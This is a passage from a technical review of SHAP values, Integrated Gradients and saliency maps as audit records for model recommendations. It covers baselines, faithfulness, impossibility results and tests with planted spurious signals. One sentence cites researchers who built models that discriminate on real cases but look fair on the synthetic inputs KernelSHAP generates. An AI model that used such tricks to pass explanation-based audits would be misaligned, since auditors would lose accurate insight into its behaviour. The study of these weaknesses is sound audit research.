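# SHAP values and saliency maps as an audit trail for AI recommendations: what the evidence shows

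## What SHAP values and saliency maps compute, and what an audit trail needs

Feature attribution explains a single output of a trained machine-learning model by dividing that output among the inputs, with one number for each input. If a model uses a row of sensor values to estimate a 90% chance of pump failure, the attribution might appear as a bar chart with one bar each for vibration, temperature and age. If the model takes photographs of welds, the attribution usually appears as a saliency map, a heatmap with strong colours over the pixels that received large numbers. Saliency maps can also be made for signals, where they highlight time points. These methods are post-hoc, meaning that they run after training and don't change the model.

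Engineers store these attributions with a model's recommendations as the reason for each one. Months later, someone else should be able to check from the record why the system advised taking a pump out of service. The engineer on duty should be able to use the same attributions to decide whether to follow the advice. Both uses depend on how well the attributions reflect what the model relies on, and the engineer's use also depends on how people respond to seeing them.

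### SHAP values

SHAP values use a rule from game theory. In 1951 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a sum that players earn together. The players join one at a time, and the total rises by some amount as each one joins. Each player receives the average of their amounts over every possible joining order. In feature attribution, the players are the inputs and the sum is the model's output.

Suppose a pump-failure model has two yes/no inputs, high vibration (v) and an old service flag (s), which someone once set in the maintenance database to mark the pump as due for service. Its outputs are f(0,0) = 0.10, f(1,0) = 0.30, f(0,1) = 0.50 and f(1,1) = 0.90. The case to explain is a pump with both, (1,1), and the baseline is a pump with neither, (0,0). A baseline is the reference input, or set of background data, that the method compares the case with.

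| Order of joining | Vibration adds | Flag adds |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration, then flag | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Flag, then vibration | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Vibration gets an attribution of 0.30 and the flag gets 0.50. They add up to 0.80, which is the model's output of 0.90 minus its average output of 0.10 on the baseline. The property that attributions add up to this difference is called completeness.

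For a model with M inputs, write val(T) for the output when the model knows only the inputs in the set T. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (M − |T| − 1)! / M! ] × [ val(T ∪ {i}) − val(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T of the other inputs. The right-hand bracket is what input i adds to the set T. The left-hand bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in T come before i. With two inputs that share is always one half, hence the plain averages in the table.

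Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this rule into mainstream machine learning under the name SHAP. They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one term per input, only Shapley values have three properties together. The first two are completeness, which they call local accuracy, and giving an absent input zero. The third is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every set of other inputs, its attribution does not fall.

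That is a strong result about how to divide a sum, but the attributions don't determine how much the output would change if an input changed. In the pump model, vibration alone adds 0.20 and the flag alone adds 0.40, while the two together add 0.80. The extra 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley rule gives half of it to each. Now consider a model without interaction that outputs 0.10 with neither input, 0.40 with vibration alone, 0.60 with the flag alone, and 0.90 with both. It gets the same attributions of 0.30 and 0.50, but clearing the flag when both are present would lower its output by 0.50, compared with 0.60 in the pump model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves far more general results of this kind.

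The formula also does not define val. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so software has to simulate removing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field's mathematics, lists three usual ways. The software can replace the missing input with one fixed reference value, as in the pump example. It can draw replacements from a set of background cases and average the outputs, which is the interventional version. Or it can average only over cases that agree with the inputs it still knows, which is the conditional version.

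Changing only the baseline can change the attributions. If the reference pump already has the flag (0,1), vibration gets 0.40 and the flag gets zero. If the background data are half (0,0) and half (0,1), vibration gets 0.35 and the flag gets 0.25. The flag's share of the same output can therefore be 0.50, 0.25 or zero, and each value is correct for its baseline.

The choice between interventional and conditional values matters whenever inputs are correlated, as sensor readings usually are. For example, a model might ignore the flag and return 0.90 for a vibrating pump and 0.10 for a quiet one. Half the pumps in the fleet vibrate, and all of those pumps, but no others, have the flag. For a flagged, vibrating pump, the interventional values are 0.40 for vibration and zero for the flag. The conditional values are 0.20 for each, because vibration can be inferred from the flag.

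Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, also found that conditional SHAP values can credit an input the model doesn't use. They trained a linear model on health-survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index, and the conditional values still gave body mass index a share of the credit. They then compared conditional and interventional rankings on a model of loan defaults by setting each applicant's top-ranked inputs to their averages. The predicted odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, the conditional ranking found more of the 40. Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data.

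The interventional version is the natural choice for an audit of the model, but it mixes one case's values with another's. This produces combinations that never occur in practice, such as a pump installed last month with 20 years of running hours, and the model's output for them may mean little.

Computing the sum takes four runs of the model with two inputs and more than a billion with 30. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, uses a regression instead. It switches sets of inputs on and off, records the outputs, and fits a weighted linear model whose coefficients are the SHAP values. A set with k of the M inputs present gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M,k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M,k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full set, which forces the coefficients to add up to the exact difference between the outputs for those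 two sets. In the pump example, turning on vibration alone adds 0.20 to the output, and turning on the flag alone adds 0.40. The coefficients have to total 0.80, so the fit with the smallest squared error adds 0.10 to each, which gives 0.30 and 0.50 again. KernelSHAP works on any model, but with many inputs it can only sample the sets, so repeated runs give slightly different values.

TreeSHAP is for models built from decision trees, which are common on tabular data. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) described the method in *Explainable AI for Trees*. It walks down each tree while tracking the proportion of all input sets that would reach each leaf. The result has no sampling noise, and the running time no longer doubles with every added input. On a kidney-disease dataset with 333 inputs, they estimated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time to reduce noise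 to a low level. TreeSHAP is exact only relative to a choice of val, and it comes in two versions. By default, when it meets a split on a removed input, it follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases went each way. The alternative draws values from background cases and treats the inputs as independent. Users choose the version with a software setting, and the two can give different numbers.

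### Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM

A small image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, too many for Shapley's procedure in most uses. Most saliency methods rely on neural networks being differentiable. The simplest map shows the size of the gradient for each pixel, |∂f/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. This describes only the model's slope at one point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

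Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-input example this gives 1, the whole change. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, and 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough in practice. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule do not always agree. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with baseline (0,0) and case (1,3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Integrated Gradients also depends on the baseline. With a black image as x′, the usual choice, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel, so a black crack in a casting gets no attribution however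 much the model depends on it.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network, at the last convolutional layer, whose units form a stack of small grids that each respond to some visual pattern. For a given class, it averages the gradient over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative sums to zero. For the networks in the paper, the result is a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software then stretches over the image. Plain gradient maps for "cat" and "dog" on the same photograph look nearly identical, while Grad-CAM produces distinct maps for them. But its maps are coarse, and setting negative sums to zero removes evidence against the class. Neither Grad-CAM nor the plain gradient satisfies completeness. They rank the parts of an image but don't divide the output among them, so they are attributions only in a looser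 sense.

### Faithful, plausible, true

A reader may take "flag: 0.50" as a statement about the model, a reason that makes sense, or a fact about the pump. It can be right in one of these ways and wrong in the others.

Faithfulness, also called correctness or fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model uses. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. They also imagine a text model whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these heatmaps because they would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted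 punctuation, but the heatmaps would not show how the model works. So neither user approval nor better decisions can establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring how faithful an explanation is.

Measures of faithfulness exist, but they can disagree. Comprehensiveness is the fall in output from removing the top-ranked inputs. In the pump model, removing the flag lowers the output by 0.60. Sufficiency is the fall in output from keeping only the top-ranked inputs, and keeping only the flag lowers it by 0.40. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that these and a third measure can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Anyone who claims that a method "is faithful" therefore needs to name the test.

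Plausibility and good behaviour also do not always improve together in experiments. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers models whose training data contained a planted spurious signal, an input that predicts the label in training but has no real connection with the task. Some training methods made the explanations more plausible without reducing the models' reliance on the signal, while others improved the models' behaviour without making the explanations more plausible.

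An attribution can describe the model accurately and seem plausible but still mislead a reader about the world. If a mechanic serviced the pump last year and nobody cleared the overdue-service flag, the flag's attribution of 0.50 still describes the model fairly. It is also plausible, because overdue service is a sensible reason to expect a failure, but this pump's service isn't overdue. Sarpong and Commey collect misreadings from published applied work, including claims that a feature "caused" a prediction and that raising an input by one unit would change the output by the amount of its attribution. Neither claim follows without strong extra assumptions.

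### What an audit trail needs

An audit trail is a stored record that lets someone else later reconstruct and check why a system made a recommendation. Most recent work on audit trails concerns language models and software agents, but the same requirements apply to recommendations. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, call for a chronological record that reveals tampering, links technical facts to the people who approved them, and is open to outside review. In one of their scenarios, a bank investigates bad mortgage advice and cannot establish which version of the model was live. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*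 (2026) proposes logging the available data, model version, computed features, thresholds and outcome for each decision. Ordinary compliance logs record little more than the fact that a system made a decision.

The items in that scheme are facts that a system can write down at the moment of decision. An attribution is something else, a calculation that someone runs on those facts, with a method and a baseline of their choosing. Time stamps and seals will preserve a misleading attribution as well as a good one. For an attribution to do the work of an audit trail, its content has to meet four requirements:

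1. The record is faithful. If it puts the flag at 0.50 and vibration at 0.30, the model really does depend on both, and more on the flag.
2. Someone else can reproduce it. Given the same model and the same pump, a second engineer gets the same numbers. Sarpong and Commey's checklist shows how much this takes: among its ten items are the exact output under explanation, the baseline, the way of simulating absence, the number of samples and the random seed.
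3. It looks different when the model is at fault. A program that painted the same red disc on every image would be perfectly reproducible and would reveal nothing. A model that has learned to read the hospital's stamp on an X-ray should produce a visibly different record from one that reads the lung.
4. A reader can use it to catch the fault. The difference has to be one that a maintenance engineer or a radiologist notices, understands and acts on, in the time they have.

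Meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the next. Researchers can settle much of the first three with mathematics and experiments on models, but they need experiments with people to settle the last.

### Trust and reliance

It matters whether those experiments measure trust or reliance. Trust is a user's stated confidence in a system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is how often the user follows the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. The two can differ, since an operator who distrusts a system may have no choice but to use it.

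Researchers can measure reliance by how often people drop their own first answer for the system's, or by how far they move towards it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists the second measure as "weight of advice". If an engineer first puts the risk of failure at 0.40, sees the model's 0.90 and settles on 0.65, she has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the advice was right. Overreliance means following wrong advice, while trust calibration means trusting and following a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

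Suppose a model gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, an engineer follows 64 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. With heatmaps, the same engineer follows 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Reliance rises from 72 to 92 recommendations, and correct decisions rise from 76 to 80. But overreliance, which means following wrong recommendations, doubles, and the engineer catches 4 of the model's mistakes instead of 12. The heatmaps would look successful in a study that reported only trust or only accuracy. Because an audit trail is meant to expose mistakes, the relevant measure is how people behave when the model is wrong.

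The results may also depend on who took part. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with a background in the domain or in AI. Unlike a novice, an engineer who has worked on the same pumps for ten years might use that experience to recognize an absurd reason in a heatmap, or to come up with a plausible justification for it.

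## What can be proved about reading a model from its attributions

SHAP values and Integrated Gradients do not establish how a model would respond to a different input. They therefore do not support the conclusion an engineer will probably draw from an attribution of +0.30 for vibration, that more vibration would raise the predicted risk. Nor do they support the conclusion the engineer might draw from an attribution of zero, that the model ignores vibration.

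An attribution can be correct about the difference between a case and its baseline but misleading about how the output responds to a small change in the input. This can happen even in a model with a single input, where completeness requires the attribution to equal the output for the case minus the average output on the baseline. For f(x) = x², with baseline −1 and case x = 1, the output is 1 at both points, so x gets an attribution of 0. But moving x to 1.1 raises the output to 1.21. For f(x) = 4x − x², with baseline 0 and case x = 3, the output is 0 at the baseline and 3 at the case, so x gets +3. But the curve peaks at x = 2, so moving x from 3 to 3.1 lowers the output to 2.79.

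People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the survival results.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attributions can fail like this for any case and any number of inputs. They treat reading an attribution as a statistical test. The reader has two hypotheses about what the model does when one input moves within a small range around the case, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls. The reader looks at the attributions and then keeps or rejects the first hypothesis, using any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin.

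Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, so a rule's specificity is its lowest value over all the models that fit the first hypothesis. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. Someone who always rejects gets a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. With guesses of this kind the two numbers always add up to 1, and the theorem is that no rule based on the attributions can beat that total:

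specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and interventional SHAP values have both properties. The baseline must also include values of the input from outside the small range, and a single training example is enough. The family of possible models must include functions that do whatever the hypotheses describe near the case and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size easily meet this condition.

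The proof relies on changing a model far from the case while leaving it the same nearby. Suppose a model's output is 0.60 for the case and rises with the input nearby. Changing the model farther away, where the baseline data lie, can bring its average output on the baseline to 0.40, which makes the attribution +0.20. A second model can have the same output of 0.60 and the same baseline average but fall with the input near the case. Its attribution is also +0.20, so nobody can use the attributions to tell which model rises and which falls. The same method can also give different attributions to two models that are identical near the case.

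The plain gradient avoids this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always shows whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in an input. The gradient has no baseline, and its values need not add up to a total. Switching to another method that satisfies the usual axioms is less promising, since *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that these axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

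The theorem does not apply to linear models. For these models, Chen and colleagues give the interventional SHAP value of an input as φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the input's coefficient, xᵢ its value and μᵢ its average. A reader who knows xᵢ − μᵢ can divide the SHAP value by it to recover the coefficient. The SHAP value's sign can differ from the coefficient's. For example, a pump that vibrates less than average gets a negative attribution for vibration even if vibration raises the risk.

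Additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, avoid these problems only in part. With a single reference case as the baseline, each attribution is exactly how much the output would fall if that input returned to its reference value. This holds because additive models have no interactions, and it fails in the pump model because vibration interacts with the service flag. But x² and 4x − x² are additive models too, so the slope can still mislead.

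None of this makes SHAP's arithmetic wrong. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a separate result about rankings that flip when someone retrains a model on correlated inputs. They stress that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. The problem is using those values to predict what would happen if an input changed slightly.

### How often the inference fails

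A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions fail. Training might rarely produce models like those in the proof, and a reader may know things about the data that help to interpret the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues address this by calculating averages and running experiments.

Suppose the model is f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the case being explained is x = 1. The baseline values are symmetrical around zero, and their squares average 0.75. The attribution is then 0.25a − 1, which is positive when a is above 4. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The two have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for about 31% of the models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time in families of this kind, although these models are too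 simple for their main theorem to apply.

For the experiments, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five were tables covering the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria, and the age of abalone, and the other three were standard image collections. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict if raising the input gave a higher output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

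SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On the tabular data, gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On the image data, every method was near chance. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with one that set each input to its minimum.

These results are good evidence against using an attribution to predict the effect of a small change, at least for neural networks. They are weaker evidence about other uses. The image tests covered single pixels, ten per test, whereas someone reading a heatmap sees regions. The networks for tabular data were small, and the experiments did not include the tree models that engineers often use for sensor data. A reader may also care about large changes, such as clearing a flag, rather than a shift of 10%.

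### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. To find out how the flag affected the pump's predicted risk, an engineer can clear the flag and run the model once more, without computing an attribution. The output drops from 0.90 to 0.30.

An input with a continuous range takes more runs, because the output might change only in a narrow part of that range. Bilodeau and colleagues assume a limit L on how fast the output can change. If an input can move by up to δ, and the user wants to detect an output change of at least ε, then n runs at random points give

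sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never reports a dependence that isn't there. The limit L matters because an output that cannot jump has to change over a stretch of inputs, and random points will eventually land in that stretch. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a sensitivity of 92% after five runs. The cost rises exponentially with the number of inputs that move together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

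Repeated querying is practical for many models, but it requires access to the model. Someone investigating a recommendation months later can rerun the model only if the archive contains the exact version and inputs. With those, a reviewer can ask questions that nobody thought of at the time, which is impossible with stored attributions alone. But like interventional SHAP values, repeated querying can run the model on inputs describing pumps that could not exist.

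### An irrelevant input with the largest SHAP value

The theorem covers inputs that can take many values, so it does not apply directly to yes/no inputs such as the service flag. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) study models whose inputs and outputs are all yes/no and judge SHAP values against a definition of relevance from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other inputs take. A sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

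One of their functions has four inputs and could describe a fault alarm. Three redundant sensors each read high or low, and a switch turns the alarm on or off. The alarm sounds if the switch is on and exactly one sensor reads low. In the case being explained, the switch is on, all three sensors read high, and the alarm is silent. The three sensor readings together guarantee silence, and no other minimal set of inputs does, so the sensors are relevant and the switch is irrelevant.

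To compute the SHAP values, Huang and Marques-Silva treat all 16 combinations of inputs as equally likely. The output is 1 for an alarm and 0 for silence. What the switch adds depends on how many sensors have joined before it:

| Sensors already known | Average output before the switch joins | Average output after | Switch adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
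| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The switch is equally likely to join first, second, third or last, so its SHAP value is the average of the right-hand column, 0.17. Each sensor's value is −0.12. An engineer who starts with the longest bar to find out why the alarm stayed silent will look at the switch. Turning the switch off would leave the alarm silent here, while a low reading from any one sensor would set it off.

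A defender of SHAP can answer that the switch should get a positive value, because SHAP values are meant to measure shifts from the average output, and knowing that the switch is on doubles that average from 0.1875 to 0.375. The model also still uses the switch, even though it is "irrelevant" in the logical sense, since this alarm can never sound with the switch off. A score that is zero whenever a flag is irrelevant to the case at hand would be little help to an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses an outdated flag. The example shows that SHAP values do not identify the inputs that guarantee an output, but this is a refutation only if they are supposed to identify them.

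Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that SHAP scores can also mislead for models that output ordinary numbers, so the problem doesn't depend on treating yes and no as 1 and 0. Their simplest model has two yes/no inputs. It returns 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it returns 1 − 6α if the second is 0 and 1 + 2α if the second is 1, where α can be any number. For the case (1,1), the first input alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0, while the irrelevant second input gets α, so the misleading score can be as large as one likes. They construct similar examples with smooth models and with models whose outputs cannot change abruptly.

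Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such models exist for any number of inputs above a small minimum, and they give lower bounds on how many there are. For four inputs, the bound guarantees that about 250 of the 65,536 possible yes/no functions (less than 0.4%) give a nonzero SHAP value to an irrelevant input in at least one case. For five inputs, the guaranteed share is below 0.002%. The bounds are loose, so the true shares may be far higher. But these shares count every possible function equally, and training does not, so they don't show how common such models are in practice. Huang and Marques-Silva leave the distribution of such functions to future research.

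*The Explanation Game* (2025) calls for abandoning existing SHAP scores where rigour is essential, but it keeps Shapley's rule and changes the quantity the rule divides. In the new version, val(T) is 1 if the inputs in T are sufficient for the output and 0 if they are not. In the alarm example, each sensor then gets one third and the switch gets zero. The new scores take more computing time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known method is fast for every classifier of those kinds.

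The program nuSHAP reduces the work for complex models by checking sufficiency only on a sample of cases, so its guarantees cover only that sample. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) compared nuSHAP's rankings of inputs with those of the standard SHAP software on 11 datasets. They scored the overlap between the top five inputs from 0 to 1, giving more weight to the highest ranks. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0 on handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. Low overlap also doesn't establish which tool is better, because each defines importance differently.

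### Credit for inputs the model never reads

In the fleet where flagged pumps and vibrating pumps are the same pumps, conditional SHAP values gave the flag 0.20, although the model uses only vibration. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains why this doesn't break Shapley's rule that a player who adds nothing gets nothing. The rule applies to val, not to the model. When the flag joins first, it raises val by 0.40, from the whole fleet's average output of 0.50 to the flagged pumps' average of 0.90, because a pump's flag indicates its vibration reading.

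Janzing and colleagues regard this as a mistake about causes. They distinguish between a property of the real object and the number entered into the program. Flags and vibration may go together on every pump in the fleet, but typing a different number into the flag field doesn't change the vibration field. So to measure an input's effect on the output, one should set that input without adjusting the others to match, as the interventional version does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP values conditionally and used interventional averages as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right quantity, and they warn against changing it to match the conditional definition more closely.

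An interventional SHAP value is always zero for an input that the model never uses, so a nonzero value, if the software computes it exactly, proves that the model uses the input somewhere. This can help an auditor who suspects that a model depends on an outdated flag. A zero value doesn't prove that the model ignores the input, as f(x) = x² shows. A nonzero conditional SHAP value doesn't prove whether the model uses the input.

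Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a catch-22. They object that conditional values depend on which columns someone includes in the explanation. The original pump model, with outputs of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, illustrates this. Suppose half the pumps vibrate and half have the flag, independently of each other. For a pump with both, vibration gets 0.175 and the flag gets 0.275. Someone then adds a second copy of the flag, from another database, to the inputs being explained. The model does not read the copy, so its outputs stay the same. But the conditional values are now 0.133 for each copy of the flag and 0.183 for vibration, so vibration ranks first. The interventional value of the copy would be zero, and the other two would not change.

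Kumar and colleagues object that the interventional version relies on unrealistic combinations of inputs, which also leaves room for deception. They cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP generates, so the explanations look fair.

Chen and colleagues, replying partly to Kumar and colleagues, argue that each version suits a different purpose, so having two is not a fatal flaw. They also defend the way the conditional version gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use. If a bank removes a sensitive attribute from its model but keeps inputs that correlate with it, conditional values can show that the attribute still has an indirect influence. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise argues that no version is correct in general and that the choice depends on the kind of explanation someone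 wants.

Even the interventional version can credit an input that played no part in a particular recommendation. *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles* (Campbell, Roder and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a small decision tree. A pump version of that tree could first check the pump's age, then check vibration for new pumps and oil pressure for old ones. The second check leads to a risk of either 0.10 or 0.90, and a quarter of the training cases end at each of the four leaves. A new pump with low vibration gets a risk of 0.10, and the tree never checks its oil pressure. But if that oil pressure would have meant a high risk in an old pump, both versions of TreeSHAP give it an attribution of +0.10. This happens because the calculation includes imaginary pumps of unknown age, and some of those go down the branch for old pumps.

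Campbell and colleagues propose a method called Eject, which stops at the first check whose input is missing and returns the average for that point in the tree. Under Eject, oil pressure gets an attribution of zero. They compared the methods on a model that predicts survival after breast cancer from gene activity. For one patient, TreeSHAP attributed the prediction mainly to an input that had almost no attribution under Eject, and two other inputs had attributions with opposite signs under the two methods. The right method for a reviewer depends on the purpose of the record. An attribution of +0.10 for oil pressure is reasonable as a statement about the whole tree, but it would mislead a mechanic who wants to know which readings led to the recommendation for this pump.

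## Tests on models with planted faults and irrelevant inputs

If a heatmap from an ordinary trained network highlights the wrist in an X-ray of a hand, there is no known correct explanation to show whether the network used the wrist. Researchers therefore build models whose correct explanation they know in advance, usually by planting a fault. They paste a mark onto the training images of one class, let the network learn that the mark predicts the class, and then check whether the heatmaps highlight the mark. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) stress in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that the correct explanation is the one that fits the model, even if the model relies on something absurd.

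### Randomising the network

In the best-known early study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned, without planting a fault. In one test they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. In the other they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't help anyone find a fault in the model. Some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using any model.

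Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but Guided Backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures cleaner. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised.

With Integrated Gradients, the pattern of positive and negative attributions lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph in the map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) traces such similarity to multiplication by the input, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in Integrated Gradients, which copies the structure of the picture into the map whatever the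 model's weights are. The paper also reports that the conclusions for images don't transfer directly to text.

Later work weakened both verdicts. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. If an image shows only a handwritten digit on an empty background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to the digit, so correct maps for the trained and untrained networks could look alike. Yona and Greenfeld added a shape to some of the digit images and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. It did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

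Passing the checks does not establish much either. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of pure noise score close to the best possible, since two noise maps never resemble each other. Gradients in deep networks look rather like noise, which helps them pass. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, a faithful map has to leave out the lake both before and after the upper layers are randomised, and that similarity lowers its score. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image with a blurred copy and measured the change in output, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients.

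The checks can still rule out a method that gives the same picture for every model. But a randomised network is an extreme case, and an auditor is more likely to face a network that works well but has learned one wrong thing.

### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted faults of that kind. Their models sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, graded knee X-rays for arthritis, and classified photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of one class.

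They then confirmed that the models had learned the planted faults. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to another class, then counted how many the model moved to the contaminated class. They classed a model as faulty if more than 85% moved, and as sound if, for every class and all three signals, fewer than 10% did.

The researchers made four kinds of map for these models: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. As a rule of thumb, they counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high.

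Three of their comparisons matter most for an audit:

- **Known signal:** the faulty model's map of a tagged image, compared with a map that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **False alarm:** the sound model's map of a tagged image, compared with the same tag-only map. A high score is bad, because this model doesn't use the tag.
- **Unknown signal:** the faulty model's map of an untagged image, compared with the sound model's map of that image. A high score is bad, because someone who never sees a tagged image will notice nothing odd.

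| Images | Map | Known signal | False alarm | Unknown signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Hands | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Hands | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
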